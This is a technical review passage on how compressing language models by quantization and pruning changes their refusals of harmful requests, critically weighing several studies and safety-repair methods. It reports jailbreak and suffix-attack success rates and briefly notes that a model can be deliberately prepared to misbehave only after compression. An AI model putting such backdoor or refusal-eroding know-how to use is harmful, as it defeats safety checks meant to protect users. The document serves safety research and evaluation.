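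Developers often test a compressed model's quality first and test its safety later or not at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a good quality score justifies skipping the safety tests. The study compares 51 versions of six models, which have about 1 to 7 billion weights each. Forty of the versions, mostly GGUF files, cover up to seven precision levels per model, and the other 11 use the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ formats.

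The three quality measures were BERTScore (how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning), ROUGE-L (how closely it matches the reference in wording) and coherence. The safety tests covered refusal of AdvBench requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality dropped by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 compressed versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it.

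| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
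| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety measures across each model's precision levels, using 36 pairings of one quality measure with one safety measure. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. Kadadekar compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. For example, a model with high quality scores might refuse more than a model with low ones, so quality and refusal would rise together in the combined data, even though compressing the better model could raise its quality and lower its refusals.

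The 36 splits are weaker evidence than they seem. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six would have the same sign with probability 1/32, so about 97 percent of pairings would split by chance. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 in every model, more than half of the pairings would probably split, because each correlation is calculated from about seven versions. The splits count against a strong, dependable relationship, but they do not show that the relationship reverses from model to model. Kadadekar also treats the hidden dangers as the decisive evidence.

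The largest losses of refusal may come from a difference in software rather than from quantization. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers, compared with 2 of the 34 compressed GGUF versions. One GGUF format also uses about 4 bits, yet a judge model found that it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points, while AWQ and GPTQ changed it by up to 57 and 51 points. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files with different software from the AWQ and GPTQ versions, and the baselines appear to come from the GGUF series. Programs can differ in how they format a request for the model, which can affect both the style of an answer and whether the model refuses. The 8-point rise in quality is also hard to explain by rounding errors alone. Running the uncompressed models in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions would settle whether quantization caused the losses.

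Kadadekar's conclusion holds without those seven cases, because one model that keeps its quality but loses refusals is enough to show that the shortcut is unsafe. The 3-bit Llama and 2-bit Qwen files are two such models. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found another in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, which used the same chat format at every precision. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 59.6 to 58.9 percent, but its refusal of harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose slightly.

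Kadadekar also proposes a warning index based on how much the wording and length of refusals change. The index flagged all ten cases in the table and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions low-risk. But Kadadekar set its cutoffs on the same data, and calculating the index requires giving the model harmful requests, so it saves little work compared with counting refusals.

### Lost and gained refusals in small models

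A fall in the refusal rate is the difference between refusals lost and refusals gained. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six models and reported how many answers changed between refusal and compliance, and how many of those changes were lost refusals. Subtracting the lost refusals from the total changes gives the refusals gained, which the paper does not list. Each cell in the table shows refusals lost, then refusals gained.

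| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% magnitude pruning | 20% magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi 3.5 mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

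The total number of refusals rose in 12 of the 24 cases, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 6, although Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades safety. None of the six declines is large enough to rule out chance (a sign test gives p = 0.18 or higher). Over all 24 cases, the models lost 125 refusals and gained 145.

The lost refusals can still matter, because the original model declined those harmful prompts. An unchanged total can hide them, just as average accuracy hid damage to particular classes in image classifiers. However, many of the changes may only be in wording. The keyword test checked at most 64 tokens and counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, so an answer that began with a warning would count as one. Comparing two slightly different 16-bit runs would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated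 to compression.

### Why the measurements disagree

Three further studies help explain the conflicting results. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA 13B, which accepts images and text. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantized two Qwen3 models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) concerns the key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for the model to use as it writes. The table compares selected measurements.

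| Study | Compression and severity | Model | Safety measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Breaks and What Comes Back* | 12.5–25% of layers removed | four models, 1.2–1.7B | unsafe prompts refused | 66–97% → 29–51% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Wanda, 20% of attention weights | Llama 2 7B Chat | jailbreak prompts refused | up 8.5% |
| Elluru and colleagues | Wanda, 10% | LLaVA 13B | coherent refusals | 39% → 37% |
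| Elluru and colleagues | Wanda, 50% | LLaVA 13B | coherent refusals | 39% → 22% |
| Elluru and colleagues | 4-bit | LLaVA 13B | coherent refusals | 39% → 34% |
| Li and colleagues | magnitude, 20% | Qwen2.5 7B | harmful prompts refused | down 5 points |
| Li and colleagues | 4-bit | Llama 3.2 1B | harmful prompts refused | up 11 points |
| Kadadekar | GPTQ, 4-bit | Llama 3.2 1B | harmful prompts refused | down 68 points |
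| Twagirayezu and Mitra | GPTQ, 4-bit | Qwen2.5 7B | harmful medical requests refused | 37% → 31% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | AWQ, 4-bit | Qwen3 4B | unsafe requests fulfilled | 15% → 11% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | plain 4-bit | Qwen3 4B | unsafe requests fulfilled | 15% → 19% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | plain 4-bit | Qwen3 1.7B | unsafe requests fulfilled | 57% → 78% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how heavily the models were compressed. In LLaVA, refusals declined gradually up to 30 percent sparsity and had dropped sharply by 50 percent sparsity. DeepSeek-7B showed a similar threshold in the key-value cache results. None of its refusals turned into compliance at 5 or more bits, but 6 percent did at 4 bits and 65 percent at 3 bits. These percentages seem to come from only 17 refusals. The threshold varied among the nine models in that study, and no number of bits was safe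 for all of them.

Some reported losses of safety are losses of competence. A judge model sorted LLaVA's replies into coherent refusals, incoherent replies and coherent harmful answers. At 50 percent sparsity, refusals fell from 39 to 22 percent, incoherent replies rose from 0 to 22 percent, and harmful answers fell from 61 to 56 percent. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate rises from 61 to 78 percent, but if only coherent harmful answers count, the same model appears slightly safer.

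Something similar probably happened in the smaller Qwen3 model. At 4 bits, it fulfilled 78 percent of unsafe requests according to the judge, up from 57 percent. But 42 percent of its replies were incoherent, meaning that more than 30 percent of their three-word sequences were repeats, and its score on programming tasks fell from 41 to 9 percent. At most 58 percent of its replies could therefore be both coherent and compliant, so the share of coherent harmful answers can hardly have increased. A repetitive reply could still contain harmful information, but the 21-point rise is not evidence that the model gave more of it.

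The larger Qwen3 model kept its ability to follow instructions. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose or fell by about 4 points depending on the 4-bit method, which could be chance with 300 prompts. Its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 43 to 54 percent under plain 4-bit quantization, which is unlikely to be chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects refusal more in borderline cases than in blatant ones, which would fit the idea that answers closest to the boundary between refusing and complying change first.

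How researchers judge refusal can matter more than how they compress the model. For the 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar found that phrase matching and a judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Two judge models agreed on 90 percent of 11,470 answers, and switching between them did not change the status of any of the ten versions in the earlier table. Phrase matching did better in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, where it agreed with a human reader on 92 percent of 240 replies.

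A model's size alone does not reliably predict how well its refusals withstand compression. The Llama models fit the common claim that larger models hold up better. At 20 percent sparsity, the 1-billion-weight model lost 14 refusals and the 8-billion-weight model lost 4. But Gemma 2 2B was among the most stable of the six models, and Mistral 7B lost about as many refusals in total as Llama 3.2 1B.

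The choice of calibration data can also change the result, as Chhabra and Khalili found when they pruned Llama models with and without refusals in the data. Quantization can be just as sensitive to this choice. Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced the usual Wikipedia text with medical exam questions when they quantized five models to 4 bits. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on that exam fell from 53 to 27 percent, while Med42, a medical model, improved from 26 to 56 percent on a different exam. Some of this may reflect whether the models answered in the expected format, since the uncompressed Llama model scored 18 percent on the second exam, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The refusal tests used only the models calibrated on Wikipedia, so the effect of the exam questions on refusal is unknown.

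All these results concern accidental changes. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to misbehave only after compression, so the compressed version needs its own safety tests.

### Does compression damage the weights that scores link to refusal?

Papers on compression often explain the loss of refusal by saying that pruning removes safety weights because they look unimportant. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes them as low-magnitude but highly specialized weights that the pruning algorithm treats as noise. Li and colleagues explain their results similarly, but they counted refusals without identifying the deleted weights, so their experiment cannot test the explanation.

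There is some reason to doubt that light magnitude pruning changes refusal by deleting the weights with the highest Wanda scores on refusals. Pruning at 10 or 20 percent deletes only very small weights. Because the Wanda score multiplies a weight's magnitude by the norm of its input, these weights can score high only if their inputs are unusually large. Suppose the deleted weights are all smaller than 0.005 and the top refusal weights score at least 0.05. A deleted weight would then need an input norm above 10 to belong to the top group. Some inputs in language models are that large, so pruning may delete some top-scoring weights, but most should survive. The explanation is more plausible at higher sparsity, or if the important inputs are large only on refusals.

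The closest measurement for quantization comes from Kadadekar, who selected the 5 percent of outputs in each layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization disturbed these outputs 1.39 times as much as the others. If the error was measured in absolute terms, some of this difference is expected, because outputs that vary a lot also tend to be large. The ratio was no higher in the quantized versions that lost many refusals than in the others (p = 0.98). The direction in activation space associated with refusal also stayed almost the same in every quantized version (cosine similarity above 0.97), so neither measurement could be used to identify which models would stop refusing.

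Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to rank 81 components of LLaVA by how much each affected refusal. They then pruned the 30 highest-ranked components to 50 percent sparsity and left the rest intact. The model gave coherent refusals to 32.5 percent of harmful inputs, compared with an average of 32.6 percent when they pruned 30 random components instead. Pruning the other 51 components did more damage, but it also removed more weights. Coherent refusals fell to 27.7 percent, and 12.6 percent of replies were incoherent. If the researchers drew the random sets from all 81 components, each set would have contained about 11 of the top 30, which makes a difference harder to detect. Still, the result counts against the idea that refusal erodes mainly because pruning hits a few critical components. The ranking could not have found a critical set of individual weights, so the result does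 not rule one out.

Refusal can also erode without any change to the weights. Quantizing the key-value cache alters only stored activations, yet it reversed many refusals. Models also refused more harmless prompts while complying with more unsafe ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. Lost safety weights cannot explain these cases, though different kinds of compression may damage refusal in different ways.

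Testing the explanation directly would take three steps:

- Compute the set difference for refusal in the intact model, prune the model for ordinary use, and count how many of the selected weights the pruning deleted. If the set contains 3 percent of the weights and pruning deletes half, chance alone would put 1.5 percent of all weights in both groups.
- Delete only the weights in both groups from the intact model. Refusal should fall if their loss is enough to cause the erosion, and it should fall by more than when researchers delete random weights of similar importance to ordinary text.
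- Put the same weights back into the pruned model, and compare the result with restoring an equal number of other deleted weights.

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) comes close to the third step. It uses importance scores to find deleted weights that matter to safety, but does so to repair pruned models. A successful repair would show that restoring those weights helps. Showing that their loss caused the erosion would also require evidence that restoring other deleted weights helps less.

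## Using importance scores to keep or restore safety in compressed models

Engineers can use importance scores to repair a compressed model that refuses too little. The scores can identify deleted weights to put back, damaged weights to replace, channels to spare from compression, or weights to remove because they help produce unsafe answers. Researchers have tried all four, and in each case the model gave fewer unsafe answers. It is less clear whether the scores caused the improvement. A random selection of the same size might have helped too, or the model might have begun to refuse more requests of every kind. Adding refusals to the calibration data may work just as well, with almost no extra effort.

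### Putting deleted weights back

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (HSR) repairs pruned models that accept images and text. It selects attention heads first and then single weights inside them:

1. Nearly silence each head of the original model in turn, and measure how far the main directions of the model's activations on harmful requests rotate.
2. Keep the few heads that cause the largest rotation.
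3. Within those heads, restore the deleted weights that belong to

restored set = (S_safety(q) ∩ S_utility(p_max)) − S_utility(p)

S_utility(p) contains the weights that pruning kept. With 50 percent sparsity, q at 35 percent and p_max at 70 percent, a restored weight ranks in the top 35 percent on refusals and between 50 and 70 percent from the top on ordinary data, so ordinary pruning deleted it by a small margin. The set difference from the 2024 refusal experiments would also include weights that matter very little to ordinary tasks.

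The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over two benchmarks, with Wanda at 50 percent sparsity.

| Model | Intact | Pruned | Repaired | Weights restored per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5 |
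| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 79.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 180.3 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, about 6,500 restored weights recovered 27 percent of the lost safety. The return per weight varies enormously, though. Relative to the number of deleted weights, each restored weight in Qwen2-VL reduced unsafe answers about 600 times as much as one in the Vicuna model. (An appendix describes similar shares with percentages ten times as large, so the absolute counts are uncertain.)

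Several of the gains are also small. With SparseGPT instead of Wanda, HSR recovered 34 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's lost safety, which was 4 answers out of about 970. The full recovery in the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT came from the best of several settings, which were apparently compared on the test prompts. With q at 50 percent, the recovery was 54 percent.

The restored weights may be important in general rather than specifically for safety. When the researchers pruned Qwen2-VL to 60 percent sparsity, HSR raised its average utility from 48.2 to 63.4 percent but lowered unsafe answers only from 27.1 to 25.6 percent. They did not compare HSR with restoring random weights from the same heads, or weights chosen by ordinary scores alone. The closest comparison restored every deleted weight in the selected heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 650 times as many weights as HSR, and 9.4 percent of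 answers on one benchmark were unsafe, compared with 9.0 percent for HSR. The researchers infer that some of the extra weights harm safety, but the difference is only two answers out of 500.

HSR recovered about 21 percent of the lost safety in two models pruned in the 2:4 pattern. But filling in a zero breaks the pattern in that group of four weights, so the repaired model could lose its hardware speedup. The tests did not measure over-refusal.

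### Copying weights from a safer model

HSR's approach resembles an earlier repair for a different kind of damage. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, wanted to restore refusal after a customer fine-tunes a model on data that contain harmful examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a reference model that exaggerates the effect of safety training. If preference training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.20, the reference continues 90 percent further in the same direction, to 0.29.
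2. Approximate each layer's output on refusals with a few main directions, and select the 20 percent of weights with the largest values in the approximation.
3. Compare the selected weights in the reference and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. The layers that differ most are the most likely to be repaired.
4. Copy the selected weights from the reference into those layers.

All this applies to the small LoRA matrices, not to the full model. Yi and colleagues tested the repair on Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 5 percent of them harmful. Unlike the other three repairs, this one was compared with a random selection.

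| Weights copied from the reference | Harmful answers | Time to select |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | – |
| Random | 46.1% | – |
| Chosen by Wanda | 31.4% | 122 seconds |
| Chosen by SNIP | 30.1% | 387 seconds |
| Chosen by NLSR | 20.4% | 196 seconds |

Choosing weights by score clearly helped, but repairing randomly chosen weights still produced 29 percent of NLSR's improvement, probably because the reference model is safer throughout. Yi and colleagues suggest instead that the random set happened to include some safety weights. The exaggeration also helped, reducing the repaired model's harmful answers from 44.4 percent to 29.9 percent after fine-tuning on a news classification task.

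The repair also worked on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, where it reduced the share of harmful answers from 76.1 to 23.3 percent after fine-tuning with 10 percent harmful examples. It largely preserved accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks, but tasks such as classifying a sentence's sentiment give a model little reason to refuse, so it remains unknown whether the repair makes models refuse harmless requests.

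Part of the method also applies to compression. The original model can serve as the reference, and comparing layers could show where pruning did the most damage. This would work less well for quantization, which changes nearly every weight slightly and might leave all layers almost equally similar to the original. HSR also needs more storage than NLSR, because it adds weights to the compressed model, while NLSR overwrites weights the model already stores. An engineer could combine the two ideas by leaving the zeros in place and copying safer values into the remaining weights. Either repair avoids the problem that made freezing fail in Llama 2, as long as the model isn't trained further, since training could work around the repaired weights.

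### Sparing channels when a request looks harmful

Ordinary pruning deletes the same weights for every request. Dynamic pruning keeps the whole model in memory and chooses which parts to skip for each batch of requests, so it saves computation but not memory. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safety check to an existing dynamic method called Probe Pruning. It works on channels, each of which is one input to a weight matrix together with all the weights that read it. Their version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, has five stages:

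1. Select a few informative tokens from the batch as a probe.
2. Run the probe a few layers ahead and record its activations.
3. Compare these with stored activations from harmful and harmless prompts.
4. Score the channels with a relative of Wanda and skip the lowest. If the batch looks harmful, first reserve places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts.
5. Run the full batch through the remaining channels.

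The comparison in the third stage converts the activations into shares that add up to 1 and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions move apart:

KL = Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

Here p_c is channel c's share for the current probe and q_c is its share in the stored data. The batch should count as harmful if its divergence from the harmless data exceeds its divergence from the harmful data by a set margin. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would protect these channels on harmless prompts. With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 30 percent, 700 channels remain, and the method reserves 300 of those places when a batch looks harmful.

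The reported gain of up to 50 percent is relative. At this pruning ratio, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 57 percent of the test prompts, compared with 38 percent under ordinary Probe Pruning, a difference of 19 percentage points. The relative gains in the other two models were 37 and 13 percent.

Patel and colleagues also report a random baseline, in which Llama refused 32 percent, but that baseline skips random channels instead of reserving places for a random set of the same size. The missing control matters because the method doesn't subtract channels that are active on all text, so many of the reserved channels would probably have survived pruning anyway.

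The evidence on over-refusal is indirect but encouraging. Llama's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts rose from 62 to 74 percent, where the unpruned model counts as 100 percent. The false acceptance rate fell by only 6 points, so wrong refusals probably fell too. However, the paper's text and table give different figures for both measures. The test prompts came from the same collection as the stored activations, so the experiment does not test unfamiliar kinds of harm.

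A simpler system could use the same check to refuse flagged requests or run them on the unpruned model. Patel and colleagues did not compare their method with either option. They also tested batches of 20 prompts. If the check pools a whole batch, it might miss one harmful request among 19 ordinary ones.

### Keeping chosen weights at higher precision

In a quantized model, sparing a weight means storing it with more bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, selected weights by their SNIP scores, kept those at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4. In one test with more random sampling than usual, the unquantized Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 29.8 percent of requests, compared with 37.1 percent after ordinary 4-bit AWQ and 30.6 percent with the selected weights protected.

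The size of the protected set is a problem for this result. Chen and colleagues select 60 percent of the weights unless they state otherwise, and they state no other figure for this test. With that share, the average would be

0.6 · 16 + 0.4 · 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

which is more than an 8-bit model uses.

In a second version, Chen and colleagues retrained the selected weights to make the quantized model prefer the original model's answers over its own. The table shows results for Llama 2 at 4 bits, with utility on a scale from 1 to 10.

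| Share of weights retrained | Harmful answers | Utility | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |

Selecting weights reduced computation time by up to about an hour but improved neither safety nor utility. Chen and colleagues cite the jump to 42.2 percent as proof that identifying safety weights is critical, but that figure comes from a model with no repair. Repairing a random 60 percent of the weights would have been a better comparison.

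Preserving safety in a model quantized to 4 bits may not require selecting safety weights. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a term to the quantization objective to preserve the model's aligned behavior as well as its numerical outputs. They report that their method, using only ordinary calibration data, kept Llama, Qwen and Mistral models safer than existing methods did.

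### Deleting weights tied to unsafe answers

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* instead removes weights that help produce unsafe output. The researchers collect the target model's replies, sort them into safe and unsafe with an automated classifier, and keep 32 varied examples of each. They divide each weight's Wanda score on the unsafe replies by its score on the safe ones. Then they find the weight matrix with the strongest concentration of high ratios, delete 10 percent of its weights, recalculate and repeat. They stop once they have removed 3 percent of the model's weights.

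The greedy version follows one sequence of cuts. The beam version carries five partly pruned models forward and is meant to keep those that get worse at predicting unsafe replies but not at predicting safe ones. The table shows results for Mistral 7B Instruct. A judge model rated utility from 1 to 10.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
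| 3% deleted in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Intact, with a long safety prompt | 0.0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |

The one-pass version ruined the model because it removed 3 percent of every matrix, however little that matrix contributed to unsafe answers. Both searches could concentrate their cuts in certain matrices and adapt to the damage from earlier cuts. In Mistral 7B, the beam search pruned 27 matrices, 18 that produce the output of attention layers and 9 that produce the output of MLP blocks.

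The score itself may explain some of the difference. Dividing one Wanda score by another cancels the weight's size:

(|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖ on unsafe replies) / (|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖ on safe replies) = ratio of the two input norms

Apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator, all weights that multiply the same input get the same score, so the method tends to delete whole columns. Most matrices take as input the running total that all layers share. Deleting columns in all of them could make the entire model insensitive to the same parts of that total. The 27 matrices take values from a single layer, so the damage from pruning them may be easier to contain.

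The searches may also have deleted fewer weights. If the beam search cut each of the 27 matrices only once, it removed about 1.1 percent of the model's weights. A fairer test would compare the search with deleting the same number of weights from the same matrices in one pass. The researchers did not test random deletions of equal size either.

Beam search reduced unsafe answers in all eight models and variants tested, but utility fell in all eight and over-refusal rose in seven. In the 12-billion-weight Mistral Nemo, unsafe answers fell from 24.2 to 4.3 percent, over-refusal rose from 17.7 to 25.3 percent, and utility fell from 8.78 to 7.67. Over-refusal fell only in a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been weakened by fine-tuning. It dropped from 43.0 to 24.3 percent in that model, while utility fell from 8.61 to 7.13.

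The test requests came from HarmBench, and a check found no near-duplicates of them among the prompts used for pruning. But the same classifier sorted the training replies and graded the final ones, so the method could have removed mainly the unsafe answers that this classifier recognizes. Its developer reports that it detects 69 percent of unsafe content.

For Mistral 7B, greedy search took under 8 minutes and beam search took 41 minutes. For the 23-billion-weight model, beam search took 4.6 hours. Deleting so few scattered weights did not make the models faster, so the method is a safety edit rather than compression, but it can be combined with compression. In an 8-bit Mistral 7B, beam search reduced unsafe answers from 20.7 to 3.8 percent, but over-refusal rose from 21.0 to 41.0 percent.

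*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually prunes the parts of a model most critical to safety and fine-tunes the model to refuse again without them, so that refusal comes to depend on more of the network. A model trained this way might also lose less safety when someone later compresses it.

### Refusals in the calibration data

The table compares the four main repairs. None of the tests held out a type of harm from the selection data, so the prompts in "other collections" are new but may not cover new kinds of harm.

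| Repair | Compared with a random selection of equal size | Over-refusal | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSR | no | not measured | other collections |
| NLSR | yes, and clearly better | not measured | other collections |
| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning | no | probably fell | same collection |
| *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* | no | rose in 7 of 8 cases | other collections |

These methods also weren't compared with pruning on calibration data that includes refusals. The omission is clearest for HSR, whose pruned models were calibrated only on harmless images and instructions. Some of the safety HSR restored might never have been lost with different calibration data.

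The best evidence for this remedy comes from Chhabra and Khalili, who pruned two Llama models with Wanda. Calibrating on refusals instead of ordinary instructions prevented about three-quarters of the increase in successful suffix attacks in both models. Compared with calibrating on ordinary instructions, it lowered average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks from 61.2 to 59.5 percent for Llama 2 and from 61.7 to 61.4 percent for Llama 3. These losses are small given that the calibration data contained only refusals. But they did not test the usefulness of open-ended answers, over-refusal, or calibration on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions.

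They also tried a repair that needs no importance scores. It slightly strengthens one layer's output along the direction in activation space associated with refusal in the original model. In the Llama 2 model calibrated on ordinary instructions, this reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 24 to about 14 percent, close to the 13 percent achieved by calibrating on refusals. Accuracy changed by at most one point on any task. In Llama 3, the attack success rate fell only from 13 to about 11 percent.

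Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety after pruning to a change in this direction, but their measurements fit that explanation poorly. In both models, the direction changed more after calibration on refusals than on ordinary instructions (in Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.35 versus 0.54), yet the models calibrated on refusals were safer.

Adding refusals to the calibration data might help more with SparseGPT than with Wanda. Xu and colleagues found that, at 60 percent sparsity, the choice of calibration data changed Llama 3.1 8B's average score by up to 18.8 points under SparseGPT but by only 4.4 under Wanda. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights.

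Adding relevant text to the calibration data does not always help. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the calibration data included harmful requests, but the pruning removed whole layers and refusal still fell sharply. In the truthfulness experiments by Fu and colleagues, adding relevant text barely helped. The wrong data can also make a model much less safe if the quantization method fine-tunes it. With one such method, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 18.5 percent of requests after quantization with ten ordinary examples, and to 77.4 percent with ten examples of compliance with harmful requests.

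A direct comparison would prune one model to the same sparsity in several ways:

- with ordinary calibration data
- with a tenth of that data replaced by refusals and by helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous
- with ordinary data, followed by HSR
- with ordinary data, followed by restoring equally many weights from the same heads, chosen at random or by their ordinary scores

Researchers would leave one type of harm out of all the selection data, then test the model on that harm and on harmless requests that resemble it. The helpful answers in the second version matter because a model calibrated only on refusals could still produce the words of a refusal but lose the ability to tell when one is needed.
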